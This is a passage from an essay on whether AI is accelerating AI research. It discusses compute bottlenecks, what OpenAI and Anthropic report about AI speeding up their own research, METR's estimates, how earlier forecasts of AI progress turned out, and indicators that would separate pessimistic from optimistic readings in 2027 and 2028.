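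A shortage of compute for experiments could have the same effect. If every promising idea needs a thousand chips for a week, adding more AI researchers will mostly lengthen the queue. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four laboratories to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Epoch AI points to another limit, the need for good ways of working in parallel even when researchers are plentiful. If each step of a project depends on the previous result, adding a thousand agents will do little to speed it up.

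In a July note on the economists' paper, METR (2026) said the evidence for these bottlenecks was not overwhelming and did not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain link was how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI expects the biggest change to come later. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki suggests in his post that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, adds that the share of two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Despite this large gain, an agent that fails more than half the time still needs close supervision. Pachocki attributes only a smaller part of the progress so far to automation.

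Anthropic reports a stronger effect. Cotra quotes its statement to prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, and that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other laboratories. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several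 plausible interpretations. So nostalgebraist's preferred explanation, a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, remains possible.

Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the acceleration won't necessarily compound. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores rose 39 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the best public model of December 2026. If researchers went from almost no help to being ten times as productive over that range, their productivity rose by an average of about 6% per point. The two versions of the index aren't identical and recent gains may be above that average, but 6% is well short of 15%. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so it could still compound.

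### How earlier forecasts turned out

In late 2024, several news outlets reported that larger models were improving less than the laboratories had hoped, and commentators began to say that AI had hit a wall. They were roughly right about OpenAI's pretraining, where Mowshowitz sees little progress from 2023 to late 2025. But anyone who expected AI as a whole to stall was badly wrong, because the record ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The slowdown in pretraining also ended. If gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up, its lack of progress was never good evidence that scaling had stopped working.

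In October 2025, Ord expected compute to bring less progress, since pretraining seemed to have stalled and the reinforcement learning gains that took little compute were running out. No slowdown had appeared by mid-2026. The record score rose by 7.4 points in the six months to June, in line with the trend of 14 points a year. But Ord's forecast was about progress from compute, and nobody has published enough compute figures to test it directly.

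Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 alone and found that the median forecasts were mostly close. The table includes results from both reviews.

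| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
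| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Epoch AI's survey: score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's survey: score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |

The researchers' forecast about mathematics was the least accurate. They had in mind a result like solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

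The July revenue figure may be too high, given OpenAI's later restatement. But the two companies' third-quarter revenue was $108 billion at an annual rate, so the forecast was still too low. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

One of the two causes Todd gives for the early errors is uncertainty about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. A forecaster could make this mistake without misunderstanding how scaling works.

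The other was a misreading of the curve. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In both cases the odds of success roughly double, whereas a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter. A forecaster who adds the same number of percentage points each year will greatly underestimate progress in the middle of an S-curve, even with a perfect forecast of compute.

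A forecast can also fail when the reading behind it is correct. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a score. A forecaster who knows this and expects compute to grow tenfold will predict a gain of ten points, and will be wrong if the developer increases compute a hundredfold. Another who also expects tenfold growth, but thinks returns are twice as good as they are, will predict twenty points and be right by luck. So although the record of underestimates is a good reason to expect faster progress than most people do, it doesn't refute Ord's claim that returns to compute are poor.

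### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Fast progress in 2027 won't show which reading is right if compute is still growing fivefold a year. The best test would be a period in which compute grows more slowly. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the supply of chips is growing, progress would slow to 57% of its current pace if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, or to 74% if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. The table uses this range for the pessimistic reading.

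Forecasters can also use loss to test the readings. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. Ordinary growth in compute and algorithms is expected to cut reducible loss by 27% to 31% a year, which would bring OpenAI's loss to between 0.66 and 0.71 by the end of 2027, assuming a floor between 0.50 and 0.65. If loss instead kept falling by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, it would reach about 0.58. Forecasters should also track capability scores because, as Kaplan stresses, loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

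| Observation | Pessimistic reading | Optimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Record ECI score if compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year | Gains slow from 14 points a year to between 8 and 10 | Gains stay at 14 points a year or rise |
| 50% time horizon in the same case | Doubling time lengthens from four months to between five and seven | Doubling time stays at four months or shortens |
| OpenAI's loss at the end of 2027 | 0.66 or higher, unless compute grows unusually fast | Well below 0.66 with ordinary growth in compute |
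| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | Stays below 15% | Rises above 15% |
| Laboratories with equally good AI agents but slower growth in compute | Fall further behind | Keep pace through better algorithms |
| Revenue when a laboratory spends ten times as much | Rises less than tenfold, and the laboratory delays its next expansion | Rises at least tenfold and helps pay for the next expansion |
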